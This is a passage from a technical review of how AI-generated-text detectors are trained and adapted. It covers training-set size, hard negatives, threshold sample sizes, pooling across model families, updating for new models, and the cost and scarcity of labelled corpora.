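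"Defending Against Neural Fake News" tested how well the detector would work against a new model when few of its articles were available. The new model was the largest Grover, with 1.5 billion parameters. The training set contained 5,000 machine-written articles, x by this model and 5,000 − x by a smaller Grover with 124 million or 355 million parameters. Since nobody would know the new model's sampling settings, each of the smaller model's articles was generated with a random top-p between 0.9 and 1, while the new model used 0.96. For comparison, the detector was also trained on the x articles by the new model without any from a smaller one.

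With 16 to 256 training articles by the new model, the detector was about 50% accurate. Filling out the training set with articles by the smaller, 355-million-parameter version raised accuracy to about 78%. Even at 256 articles, the new model had written only 5% of the machine text, so the 78% comes close to measuring transfer between the two sizes. As the new model's articles replaced those by the smaller one, accuracy converged to about 92%. Little of that gain of about 14 percentage points came from the first few hundred articles.

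The 50% accuracy without the smaller model's text may exaggerate how much that text helped. If the training set still had its 5,000 human articles, they outnumbered the machine-written ones by at least 20 to 1. A detector trained on that set may label almost everything human, which gives about 50% accuracy on a balanced test. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from balancing the two classes.

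In a follow-up blog post that year, Zellers and colleagues reported that the Grover detector reached up to 98% accuracy with more training examples, compared with 92% earlier, so the curve had levelled off only because the experiment stopped at 5,000 machine-written articles. Accuracy also depended on the kind of detector. With the same number of training articles, the encoder BERT-Large reached 68.0% on the largest Grover's articles and a classifier based on short word sequences reached 63.8%, compared with 91.6% for the Grover detector. A Grover detector also recognised news by the largest GPT-2, a model from another family, with 96% accuracy.

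*Steer-to-Detect* (2026) plots performance for very small training sets, from 16 to 512 pairs of human and machine texts. The detector uses the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, which already partly separate the two kinds of text, so it works even with 16 pairs. Performance first dips slightly as pairs are added, because so few texts give an unstable estimate of the score distribution, and then improves. The tests covered GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Instant, Google's PaLM and Llama 2 70B. The training pairs came from a mixture of language models, and a larger sample contains more examples of each, so the curve combines the effects of more text and more variety.

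Other results suggest that the choice of source model matters more for transfer than the number of training examples. For example, David's o4-mini detector transferred better than the GPT-3.5 one despite being trained on far fewer examples.

### Why more of the same text stops helping

For Pangram Labs' *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), Emi and Spero trained a series of classifiers on random samples of increasing size from about ten domains. Accuracy levelled off at around 40,000 examples per domain, or 400,000 in total, counting both human and machine texts. It was still below 98% with 1 million examples.

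They also found that training converged before the classifier had gone through the data once. Their explanation is that most examples are trivially easy, so that after a few of them the classifier can already separate most machine texts from most human ones. The arithmetic of training supports this. The usual loss for one text is

loss = −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. The correction that this text makes to the classifier's score is proportional to 1 − p. A text with p = 0.5 has a correction of 0.5, and one with p = 0.999 has a correction of 0.001. In a batch of 100 texts with a single text at 0.5 and the rest at 0.999, the hard text supplies about 83% of the total correction. If a batch contains no hard text, the classifier barely changes, whatever the size of the training set.

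A random sample contains few texts that a trained classifier gets wrong. Emi and Spero's classifier, trained on 40,000 examples per domain, wrongly flagged an average of 2.29% of human texts across ten domains. At that rate, a thousand new human texts would include about 23 that it got wrong, and the other 977 would mostly repeat what it had already learned. Useful texts become rarer as the classifier improves.

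### Hard negatives and matched machine texts

Emi and Spero therefore stopped adding random texts and searched for hard negatives, meaning human texts that the classifier mistakes for machine writing. They had about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier and set 4 million of them aside for testing. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Build a starting set of about 360,000 examples, in which language models have written counterparts to the human texts.
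2. Train a classifier until it stops improving.
3. Run it over the remaining pool of human texts and collect those that it wrongly flags.
4. Pick up to 10,000 of these per domain, and have a language model write a counterpart to each on the same topic and at about the same length.
5. Add the human texts and their counterparts to the training set and train again, repeating from step 3 until the new classifier is no better than the last.

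Synthetic mirrors are AI-written counterparts to human texts that the classifier wrongly flagged. The prompt for a mirror of a restaurant review, for example, gives the name of the business, the number of stars and the length. A classifier trained on the wrongly flagged texts without their mirrors could learn that everything on those subjects is human.

Emi and Spero measured the false positive rate (FPR) on held-out human texts both before and after, so the improvement isn't simply memorisation.

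| Domain | FPR before | FPR after |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 5.34% | 0.05% |
| Questions and answers | 2.52% | 0.009% |
| Reviews | 1.81% | 0.02% |
| Scientific papers | 1.54% | 0.04% |
| Non-native English | 1.44% | 0.01% |
| News | 0.55% | 0.001% |
| Email (not in the training data) | 6.60% | 0.00% |
| Average over all ten domains | 2.29% | 0.02% |

If the email result holds, hard examples from some domains also help in a domain the classifier has never trained on. But elsewhere Emi and Spero give an FPR of 0.8% for email after the same procedure, which is a smaller improvement. They also write that performance on student essays, which they left out of the search, did not change, but in their table the FPR for essays falls from 0.75% to 0.04%. The table has no false negative rates, so some of the drop could come from the classifier flagging less text of any kind.

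The method needs a very large supply of human text. At the starting classifier's error rates, the 15 million reviews contained about 270,000 false positives, but the 165,000 texts in non-native English contained only about 2,400, below the quota of 10,000. Once the false positive rate is down to 0.02%, a pool of 24 million texts contains only about 4,800 more false positives. Emi and Spero had only 23,000 student essays, which they considered too few to search.

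According to *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026), Pangram's latest detector wrongly flags 0.0041% of human texts and misses 0.3396% of machine texts. The report also gives an AUROC of 0.9916, which must come from other texts or another task, because the two error rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.996. The detector reportedly does better than Pangram 3 on kinds of text it was not trained on.

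In a test by Ren and colleagues, an earlier version of Pangram's detector did not reliably detect GPT-5.4 text, despite its large training set. The model card for version 3.3, published in May (Pangram Labs, 2026), lists better detection of GPT-5.4 and later models, and of Claude 4.7, among the improvements.

### How many human texts a low false positive rate needs

Human text is also needed to set the threshold, and a low FPR requires a lot of it. With N human texts and a target FPR of α, only N × α texts lie above the threshold. For 4,000 texts and an FPR of 0.1%, that is four texts. A few odd essays then decide where the threshold goes, and another sample of 4,000 could put it somewhere quite different. The relative uncertainty in the resulting FPR is roughly

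1 / √(N × α)

which is 50% for four texts. Keeping it to a fraction r takes about 1 / (r² × α) human texts. For r = 10%, that means 10,000 texts for an FPR of 1%, 100,000 for 0.1% and 1 million for 0.01%.

| Human texts | Above a 1% threshold | Above a 0.1% threshold | Above a 0.01% threshold | Likely true FPR of the 0.1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 40 | 4 | 0 or 1 | 0.05% to 0.23% |
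| 40,000 | 400 | 40 | 4 | 0.08% to 0.13% |
| 400,000 | 4,000 | 400 | 40 | 0.09% to 0.11% |

The true FPR lies within the range in the last column nine times out of ten, provided that the human texts the detector is later used on resemble the ones used to set the threshold. The latter must not be in the detector's training data, because a detector tends to score its training texts more accurately than new ones. A small collection therefore has to be divided between training, setting the threshold and testing.

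For the same reason, a detector's AUROC can level off with more training examples long before the detector is ready for use. Sun and Cai's 600 human and 600 machine passages give 360,000 pairs for the AUROC, but their TPR at an FPR of 1% depends on the six highest-scoring human passages. In cross-validation, two scoring models had nearly the same AUROC, 0.988 and 0.994, but TPRs of 83.3% and 96.3%. A few human passages could account for part of that difference. An FPR of 0.1% would correspond to less than one of the 600 human passages.

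Even commercial tests, which use much larger collections, can have few errors to count. Emi and Spero's pool contained 500,000 news articles, so their FPR of 0.001% for news reflects at most five wrongly flagged articles. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period, which is compatible with a true FPR from about 0.001% to 0.036%.

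The texts must also come from the domain where people will use the detector, because millions of product reviews are no guide to how student essays score. Even if Emi and Spero used all 23,000 of their student essays, only two or three would determine the threshold for an FPR of 0.01%.

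## Training on many source models and adapting to a new one

Machine-written training texts take time and money to produce, so a developer may have to choose between many texts from one source model and a few from each of several. A pooled detector, which is trained on several source models at once, should work better on text from a new model if each added source model contributes patterns that the others lack. Most experiments increase the amount of text along with the number of models, which makes it hard to tell which of the two helped.

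### A mixed training set in 2023

Pu and colleagues (2023) tried two ways of covering all 13 of their source models. They let 13 single-model detectors vote on each text, and they trained one detector on an equal mix of text from all 13 models. On news, the vote averaged 81.1% accuracy and the mixed detector 88.0%. On GPT-4's news alone, the figures were 50.6% and 88.2%. Few of the single-model detectors recognised text by GPT-3 or GPT-4, so the others presumably outvoted them.

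Pu and colleagues then removed models from the mix and trained again. The table gives the results on news.

| Models left out of training | Average accuracy on all 13 | Accuracy on GPT-4 | Lowest accuracy on any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 88.2% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 and LLaMA 13B | 88.6% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4, LLaMA 13B, GPT-Neo 2.7B and GPT-2 1.5B | 88.2% | 85.9% | 83.6% |
| GPT-3 and GPT-4 | 79.5% | 42.7% | 42.7% |
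| LLaMA 7B and 13B | 91.6% | 93.2% | 80.8% |

Leaving out the larger model of each pair reduced accuracy only slightly, because the smaller related model stayed in the training data. This can save money, since the GPT-4 texts alone cost about $450. Leaving out GPT-3 as well reduced accuracy on GPT-4 to 42.7%, which is below chance because half the test texts were human. The detector flagged human news more often than GPT-4's, by about 15 percentage points. The remaining 11 models, including five older ones from OpenAI, did not make up for the missing closely related model.

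Training on an extra source model can also make a detector worse. With the two LLaMA models left out of training, the average on news rose by 3.6 points, although accuracy on LLaMA text fell. The average on film reviews fell slightly, so the gain on news may be partly chance.

### Separating machine traits from the traits of one family

Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Generator Barrier*, come from a different research group, despite the shared surname. Their method, called DRGD in its code repository, tries to make a pooled detector ignore whatever identifies a particular model family. It uses two labels for each training text: whether a machine wrote it, and which family the text belongs to. Training goes through these steps:

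1. Two small networks, or branches, each turn the output of the encoder BERT into a new list of numbers: a, for telling human from machine, and g, for telling families apart.
2. Each branch outputs a mean and a spread for every number, and training draws random values from the resulting bell curves. A penalty grows as these curves move away from a common reference curve, which discourages a branch from keeping information it does not need.
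3. One classifier learns to predict human or machine from a, and another learns to predict the family from g.
4. To make the first classifier robust, training disturbs a with the g of another text in the same batch:

   a′ = γ × a + (1 − γ) × [(a − mean(a)) / sd(a) × sd(g) + mean(g)]

Here γ is a random number between 0.5 and 1, and sd is the standard deviation. The part in square brackets is a, shifted and stretched to have the mean and spread of g. The method disturbs g with a in the same way, and gives machine texts an extra round of disturbance because the detector misses them more often.
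5. Training freezes both classifiers and adjusts the branches on undisturbed texts. Each branch has to help its own classifier and mislead the other. To mislead the other classifier, the method uses gradient reversal, which flips the sign of the change that would reduce that classifier's error and so increases the error.

To classify a new text, the detector uses only the human-or-machine branch, with the means instead of random draws.

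Pu, Cheng and colleagues tested DRGD on 20 language models in seven families from MAGE, a collection of human and machine texts. They trained on six families and tested on the seventh. Accuracy ranged from 68.9% on Google's FLAN-T5 models to 97.2% on the models of the research group EleutherAI. The headline gain of 24.2 percentage points is over the zero-shot detector Fast-DetectGPT, while the gain over a plain BERT classifier trained on the same texts was 0.3 to 8.0 points. When they added the components one at a time, the penalty in step 2 helped most, adding 3.4 points on Meta's OPT models and 3.2 on FLAN-T5.

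### More source models at a fixed budget

Pu, Cheng and colleagues also ran a test that kept the amount of training text constant. They trained on 12,000 texts, drawn equally from two, three, four or five model families, and tested on OPT and FLAN-T5, which were left out of training. The table compares DRGD with plain BERT and with PECOLA, a trained detector that slightly alters its training texts to become more stable.

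| Tested family | Detector | 2 families | 3 families | 4 families | 5 families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | BERT | 72.8% | 73.1% | 76.7% | 78.1% |
| OPT | PECOLA | 70.1% | 76.8% | 80.5% | 81.1% |
| OPT | DRGD | 73.1% | 73.9% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | BERT | 51.2% | 52.9% | 55.0% | 58.1% |
| FLAN-T5 | PECOLA | 56.7% | 54.2% | 57.4% | 61.3% |
| FLAN-T5 | DRGD | 54.7% | 57.0% | 61.1% | 64.5% |

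Training on five model families instead of two raised accuracy by 5 to 11 points for all three detectors, although each family supplied less than half as much text. This is good evidence for dividing a training set of this size among more families. DRGD itself contributed less. With five families, it beat PECOLA by 2.1 points on OPT and 3.2 on FLAN-T5, and with fewer families PECOLA was sometimes ahead. A fourth detector, IT:CLUST, gained almost nothing from the extra families.

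Pu, Cheng and colleagues conclude that diversity in the training data matters and volume does not. Their experiment varied only diversity, so it can't show that volume doesn't matter. Their other results suggest that volume helps too. With six families and up to 117,600 texts, DRGD reached 89.1% on OPT and 68.9% on FLAN-T5, 5.9 and 4.4 points more than with five families and 12,000 texts. Some of that gain may come from the sixth family.

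Which families are in the training mix also matters. A mix of two may leave out the closest relative of the tested family, while the mix of five includes every candidate. A comparison with the full MAGE collection supports this. Pu, Cheng and colleagues had dropped seven models that closely resembled others, and when they restored them, DRGD's accuracy on FLAN-T5 rose from 68.9% to 77.4%, the largest rise for any family. Two of the restored models were versions of T0, which, like FLAN-T5, is a further-trained version of Google's T5. The full collection also has more text, which may explain part of the rise.

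DRGD was trained on a diverse set of older models but generalized poorly to newer ones. Its accuracy was 61.8% on GPT-4, 68.7% on GPT-5, 57.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 71.0% on DeepSeek-R1. Plain BERT scored between 51.6% and 63.3%. Similarly, Nakajima and Mizuno's detector missed most of GPT-5's rewrites, even though it was trained on every earlier OpenAI model in their study.

### Pooled detectors at a false positive rate of 0.1%

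David built three pooled detectors for a much stricter standard, an FPR of 0.1%. One was trained on text from four OpenAI models, one on text from four Anthropic models and one on text from all eight. They use a larger encoder, DeBERTa-v3-large, and a second round of training that concentrates on hard negatives and on machine texts that score close to the threshold.

The scoring is stricter as well. David splits each document into overlapping windows of up to 256 tokens. For each window, he finds the share of human windows of similar length that score at least as high, and the smallest share, p, sets the document's score:

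document score = −log10(p)

If only 1 in 1,000 human windows scores as high as the document's most suspicious window, the document's score is 3.

The table gives the average of three training runs that differed only in their random seed, with the lowest and highest TPR in brackets. "One family" means the detector trained on that developer's models only.

| Tested model | TPR at 0.1% FPR, one family | TPR at 0.1% FPR, both families | FPR at 90% TPR, one family | FPR at 90% TPR, both families |
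|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 33.8% (11.4–68.3) | 36.2% (4.7–88.0) | 1.16% | 0.59% |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% (57.9–95.4) | 38.0% (7.7–90.0) | 0.23% | 0.53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.7% (26.6–69.0) | 33.1% (3.0–77.6) | 0.73% | 0.55% |
| o4-mini | 51.3% (35.6–67.1) | 29.8% (3.9–66.6) | 0.43% | 0.60% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47.9% (41.9–57.9) | 36.0% (7.4–79.9) | 0.53% | 0.58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.6% (37.4–90.5) | 34.9% (7.5–82.2) | 0.41% | 0.61% |
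| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.1% (21.6–74.2) | 35.5% (18.3–69.7) | 0.43% | 0.53% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.8% (25.3–76.8) | 36.8% (15.0–78.5) | 0.36% | 0.52% |

David concludes that pooling both families lowers the TPR, and suggests that more varied training data give the detector conflicting signals. The averages fit this conclusion for seven of the eight models, but the evidence is weak. On GPT-4o, the three runs of the two-family detector caught 7.7%, 16.4% and 90.0% of the texts, while the OpenAI-only runs caught 57.9%, 65.5% and 95.4%. The averages differ by 34.9 points, only about 1.2 times the standard error of the difference, so chance could easily produce the gap. The agreement across models adds little, because the same three runs produced all eight two-family averages.

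When only the best run for each model is compared, the two-family detector does better on four models and worse on four. In its other two runs, it never caught more than 21% of any model's texts. Pooling may therefore have made training less reliable without lowering what a good run can achieve, though three runs are too few to establish this. The threshold is unlikely to have caused the variation between runs, since David's human pools contain millions of documents. He attributes the variation to small training sets, short texts and a second training round whose settings he did not fully tune.

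The last two columns give the FPR at which a detector catches 90% of machine texts. Training on both families lowers this FPR for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 and raises it for the other six models. Averaged over the four OpenAI models, it is 0.64% for the OpenAI-only detector and 0.57% for the two-family one. Averaged over the Anthropic models, it is 0.43% for the Anthropic-only detector and 0.56% for the two-family one. The two-family detector's average TPR rises from below 40% to 90% as the FPR rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%. Many machine texts must therefore score just below the stricter threshold, so a slight shift in the scores of a few human documents can change the TPR greatly. David chose the thresholds that catch 90% of the machine texts using the test set itself, so a threshold fixed in advance may not achieve the same results.

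The thesis does not compare a pooled detector with a specialised one under the same conditions, because David's within-family tables come from a smaller encoder at a false positive rate of 1%.

### Preparing for a model with no labelled text

Adaptation to a new model can start before anyone has labelled text from it. The aim is then to learn features that several source models share, as in DRGD. *EAGLE* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) had already used gradient reversal to do this. Its RoBERTa-based detector learns to tell human from machine text while making it hard for a second classifier to guess the source model. It also learns to treat a text and a copy with some words replaced by synonyms as nearly the same.

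Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained EAGLE on news written by five of six older models, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and Grover, and tested it on news written by three newer models. They did this six times, leaving out a different older model each time. The table compares EAGLE with a plain RoBERTa detector trained on the same data.

| Tested model | Plain mixture, average TPR | Plain mixture, best | EAGLE, average TPR | EAGLE, best |
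|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.0% | 98% | 86.2% | 99% |
| GPT-4 | 32.5% | 64% | 58.0% | 99% |
| Claude | 36.7% | 69% | 40.7% | 97% |

Each of the six mixtures contained five training models, yet EAGLE's results on GPT-4 had a standard deviation of 37 points across them. The choice of models evidently matters as much as their number. The "best" columns are of little use to a developer, who would need labelled text from the new model to identify the best mixture. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also give no FPR for this test, so part of EAGLE's lead may come from flagging more texts of every kind.

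In a separate test on the older models, EAGLE had an AUROC of 0.980 on XLM, a multilingual model from Facebook, compared with 0.864 for the plain mixture. Removing both of EAGLE's special components should leave little more than the plain mixture, but the AUROC was still 0.970, so most of the apparent gain on that model came from something other than the method. Performance generally rose as the number of training models increased from three to five, but the amount of text does not appear to have been held constant.

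### Adding a few labelled examples

When a new model comes out, a developer can generate text with it and continue training the detector on that text. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *On the Generalization and Adaptation Ability of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, measured the effect on academic writing. They had five models revise passages from papers, books and Wikipedia, trained detectors on text from models other than Llama 3.1, and tested them on Llama 3.1 text. Adding a limited number of labelled Llama texts to the training data raised F1 by 13.2% on average.

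Some of that gain may have come from a better threshold. Zero-shot detectors improved as well, and labelled texts can only change their threshold or the simple classifier applied to their score. When a trained detector improves after a few examples, developers can check whether resetting the threshold alone would have helped as much. In the Grover experiment, the rest of the training text came from a smaller model in the same family as the new one, and the first few hundred examples from the new model added little.

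### Updating without the old training text

A detector trained only on the new model's text tends to lose the ability to recognise earlier models, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The simplest remedy is to retrain on all the texts, but a developer may no longer have the old ones or the right to use them. Liu and colleagues tested several alternatives on source attribution, which means identifying the model that wrote a text. Their detector first learned to distinguish human writing and four models, and then had to learn a fifth model.

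With RoBERTa, training on the new model's texts alone gave a macro-F1 of 0.599 over all six classes. iCaRL, a method that keeps up to 100 old texts per class and trains on them again, reached 0.663. Training on all six classes from the start gave 0.840. Confusing one language model with another counts as an error here, so these losses overstate the harm to a detector that only has to separate human from machine text.

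*When New Generators Arrive* (Sun, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports far better results from the same kind of update. On the same academic collection, iCaRL with a RoBERTa encoder averaged about 0.846. Training settings probably explain the gap. Liu and colleagues updated their detector in a single pass at a quarter of the original learning rate, which may have been too little training for it to recognize the new model's text.

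Sun and colleagues propose a method, RidgeFT, that needs no old texts at all. They train an encoder on the initial classes and then freeze it. A fixed calculation turns the encoder's output for each text into a list z of 4,096 numbers. For each class, they store the number of texts, the sum of the lists and a table A of the summed products of every pair of numbers in z. The weights of the final classifier follow from a formula known as ridge regression:

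W = (A_total + λI)^(−1) × B

A_total is the weighted sum of the tables for all classes, B holds the weighted sums of the lists, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The formula uses the texts only through these sums, so adding the sums for a new model gives the same classifier as refitting it on all the old and new texts, as long as the encoder and the class weights stay the same.

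Texts from larger classes get smaller weights, so a new model with few texts counts about as much as an old one with many. In a test with GPT-4o mini as the new model, macro-F1 stayed between 0.908 and 0.919 whether Sun and colleagues used all of its training texts or only 5%. The stored sums take 782 megabytes for six classes. Compression reduces this to 46 megabytes without lowering F1.

Adaptation still lowered scores on the older classes. Averaged over all tests with one new model, macro-F1 on the five initial classes fell from about 0.93 before the update to 0.902 after it, while the score on the new class was 0.804. Some of the fall is unavoidable, because a sixth class gives the detector one more way to misclassify a text. When three models were added one after another in the academic collection, F1 on the old classes was 0.913 after the first, 0.870 after the second and 0.861 after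 the third. Sun and colleagues expect the frozen encoder to become outdated as new models differ more from the initial ones, and suggest retraining it from time to time.

### What broader training costs on familiar text

Broader training can also reduce performance on the texts that a detector already handles well. Macko, Moro and Srba (2025), in *Increasing the Robustness of the Fine-tuned Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, trained the multilingual encoder mDeBERTa on news and social media posts. They then trained it again on a broader set of 981,411 texts from 16 source models, with more human texts, in more languages, and machine texts that other software had altered. SemEval and MIX, the unfamiliar collections in the table, come from other researchers' data, and MIX covers more than 75 source models.

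| Test collection | AUROC, original training | AUROC, broader training | TPR at 5% FPR, original | TPR at 5% FPR, broader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (familiar) | 0.994 | 0.996 | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| Social media (familiar) | 0.975 | 0.954 | 88.6% | 77.5% |
| SemEval (unfamiliar) | 0.831 | 0.867 | 0% | 68.4% |
| MIX (unfamiliar) | 0.550 | 0.667 | 0% | 5.0% |

The broader training raised AUROC on both unfamiliar collections but lowered TPR on social media by 11 points, although AUROC there fell by only 0.021. The original detector's TPRs of 0% arose because no threshold gave it an FPR as low as 5%. This was probably because more than 5% of the human texts shared the highest possible score.

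Macko and colleagues changed the number of human texts, the languages and the altered machine texts together, so the gain does not show the effect of source-model diversity alone. They also used 2,000 texts from the MIX collection to decide when to stop training, so MIX was not entirely unseen data.

The size of the underlying model mattered more than the added text. Gemma-2-9b, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters, was trained on the same broader set. It reached an AUROC of 0.890 on MIX and detected 52.3% of the machine-written texts in MIX at an FPR of 5%. On the familiar social media posts it detected 84.0%, less than the 88.6% that the much smaller mDeBERTa reached with the original training.

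## Why suitable training text is scarce

Training on more source models and updating a detector after each model release both require labelled text from current models, which is scarcer than human text. The public collection M4 has more than 10 million unpaired human texts but only about 147,000 pairs of human and machine texts, according to *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026). David used millions of human documents to set his thresholds, and notes that human writing is free in large quantities while access to leading models is expensive.

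His training sets show the imbalance, with about 4,000 labelled texts per domain for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o but only 667 to 800 for GPT-4.1, o4-mini and the Claude models. Half of the texts in each set are human-written. Across all domains, that leaves about 6,000 machine texts each from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, 1,200 from o4-mini, 1,000 from GPT-4.1 and 800 from each Claude model.

### What the public corpora contain

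Many researchers download an existing corpus, or collection of labelled texts, instead of generating their own. Four are widely used: HC3, which contains the ChatGPT answers on which Baidya and colleagues trained their detectors; MAGE and M4, which mix many source models and domains; and RAID, which adds many sampling settings and altered texts. Shamardina, Saidov and colleagues (2024) built a large Russian corpus in *CoAT*. Two of the newest corpora are C-HAT-240K, the Chinese texts that Yang and colleagues used in their transfer tests, and a set of Wikipedia passages from *TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026).

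| Corpus | Published | Size | Source models | Languages | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 | 2023 | About 37,000 questions with human and ChatGPT answers | ChatGPT | English, Chinese | Questions and answers |
| MAGE | 2024 | About 447,000 texts | 27 models up to GPT-3.5 Turbo, with GPT-4 in a separate test | English | Ten |
| M4 | 2024 | About 147,000 pairs | GPT-4, ChatGPT, text-davinci-003, Dolly v2, BLOOMz, a Cohere model | Seven | Five in English |
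| RAID | 2024 | More than 6 million texts | 11, including GPT-2, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2 | Mainly English | Eight |
| CoAT | 2024 | About 246,000 texts | 13 models fine-tuned for tasks such as translation | Russian | Six |
| TSM-Bench | 2026 | 152,910 machine texts | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B | English, Portuguese, Vietnamese | Wikipedia |
| C-HAT-240K | 2026 | 240,539 machine or partly machine texts | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.7-Plus, GLM-5.2 | Chinese | Five |

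At the end of 2026, the leading models on sale include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. No corpus in the table has text from any GPT-6 or Claude model. The four widely used corpora include no GPT model later than GPT-4, and a detector that Nakajima and Mizuno trained on GPT-4 text caught 0.2% of GPT-5.4's rewrites.

Researchers still use old text, partly because it lets them compare their results with earlier ones. *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (2026) tests detectors on output from ChatGPT, Dolly, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, among others. New corpora can also contain text from older models. For *DeBERTa-Sentinel* (August 2026), researchers assembled about 28,000 paraphrases by GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama and Claude models. *SnapJudge* uses newer text, 2,200 passages by Claude Sonnet 5, but they all come from one domain, mathematical and scientific papers.

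### What new text costs

Suppose a developer wants 4,000 machine texts in each of three domains from each of ten models, or 120,000 texts in all. The human counterparts are free. If each prompt has 200 tokens and each text has 300 words, or about 400 tokens, then

cost per model = 12,000 × (200 × input price + 400 × output price) / 1,000,000

with prices in dollars per million tokens. Many current models also produce reasoning tokens before they answer, and providers bill these as output, as eesel's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026) points out for Anthropic. The last column of the table therefore adds 1,000 reasoning tokens per text for every model except Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning mode.

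| Model | Input price | Output price | Cost without reasoning | Cost with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $211 | $691 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $211 | $691 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $106 | $346 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2 | $12 | $62 | $206 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $53 | $173 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $53 | $173 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 | $5 | $26 | $86 |
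| Qwen-3-32B | $0.29 | $0.59 | $4 | $11 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $3 | $9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | $0.05 | $0.08 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| All ten | | | $729 | $2,386 |

The two highest prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), an entry in a software directory. The other Claude prices are in Anthropic's *Pricing*, and the price of GPT-5.6 Terra is in OpenAI's *Pricing*. A later OpenAI list gives prices for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Stegmüller's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* reports that Sol's price stayed the same in version 6.2. For the two open models, *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) lists what the hosting company Groq charged in July 2026.

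OpenAI and Anthropic halve their prices for batches of requests that can wait, which reduces the totals to about $370 and $1,200. The $370 total is not achievable in practice, because users cannot switch off reasoning in GPT-6.2 Astra.

At these prices, token costs cannot explain why David's newer sets are so small. Bringing the GPT-4.1 set up to the size of the GPT-4o set would take 5,000 more machine texts, which would cost about $18 under the same assumptions. For Claude 4 Sonnet, 3,200 more texts in its two domains would cost about $21.

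Text is expensive to generate when the model has to read a long document first. The SnapJudge team gave the model the full source of a scientific paper for each passage and paid about $0.03 per passage. In *PeerReveal* (2026), 3,620 machine-written or machine-rewritten peer reviews cost about $600, or $0.17 each. At that rate, 120,000 texts would cost about $20,000. The 1,001,145 documents in the *IdeaLens* (2026) corpus cost $66,428 even at batch prices, including $40,255 for a model to extract an outline of each document. In *Sem-Detect* (2026), the fully machine-written reviews cost about as much in total as the far more numerous machine-edited ones, because a model needs the whole paper to write a review but only the human review to edit one.

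Some of the text a developer pays for is also unusable. Yang and colleagues discarded texts that were malformed, cut off, or much longer or shorter than the human original. When Kimi K2.6 filled gaps in literary passages, only 678 of about 1,333 texts passed this check.

Money can solve this part of the shortage. A company can easily afford even the higher estimates, but $20,000 is a lot for a student writing a thesis.

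### The delay after a release

Researchers can't collect text from a model before its release, whatever their budget, and they then need time to build and publish a corpus. The journal that published CoAT received the paper in June 2023 and printed it in September 2024. TSM-Bench appeared in 2026, and its newest source models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer models can come out within months. OpenAI's price list still had GPT-6 Astra as its latest model in September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November.

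Detector companies face the delay too: Pangram's update for GPT-5.4 came about two months after that model's release.

Researchers can shorten the delay by publishing the procedure along with the texts. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) argues that benchmarks should be recipes instead of datasets, because fixed corpora become outdated quickly. MAGE has such a recipe: a model receives the first 30 words of a human text and continues it. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* repeated this procedure with Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 4 Scout and GLM-5.2, keeping the same human texts and the same training and test split. It also used GPT-5.6 Sol to continue the human texts that GPT-4 had continued for the original corpus, which allows a direct comparison of the two models. A developer with the recipe and access to a new model could do the same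 on the day of its release.

### Too few kinds of prompt

The MAGE recipe is also limited because few people use a language model to continue a text from its first 30 words. Quaremba and colleagues criticise earlier corpora for relying on generic prompts, such as a request to write an article about machine learning. They instead chose four tasks based on surveys of how Wikipedia editors use language models: writing the opening paragraph of a section, continuing a paragraph, summarising an article, and rewriting a biased passage in neutral language.

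For an opening paragraph, the model received the article and section titles, up to ten questions about the content of the human paragraph, and relevant passages from a search. Its output was much closer to the human text than when it received a bare request. BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for shared word sequences, rose from 0.02 to 0.25 in English.

Detectors trained on text from these tasks also worked on generic text, even from other domains, but detectors trained on generic text did not work on the tasks. Quaremba and colleagues conclude that detectors trained on generic text learn superficial quirks of machine output. Accuracy was lower on the tasks than on generic text, by up to 32% for zero-shot detectors, 20% for ready-made trained detectors and 10% for detectors trained on the tasks themselves.

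Covering many kinds of prompt leaves a corpus with fewer texts of each kind. C-HAT-240K combines six models, five domains and 11 ways of using a model in writing, from filling small gaps to composing a text from a detailed outline. That makes 330 combinations averaging about 730 texts each, close to the size of David's smallest sets.

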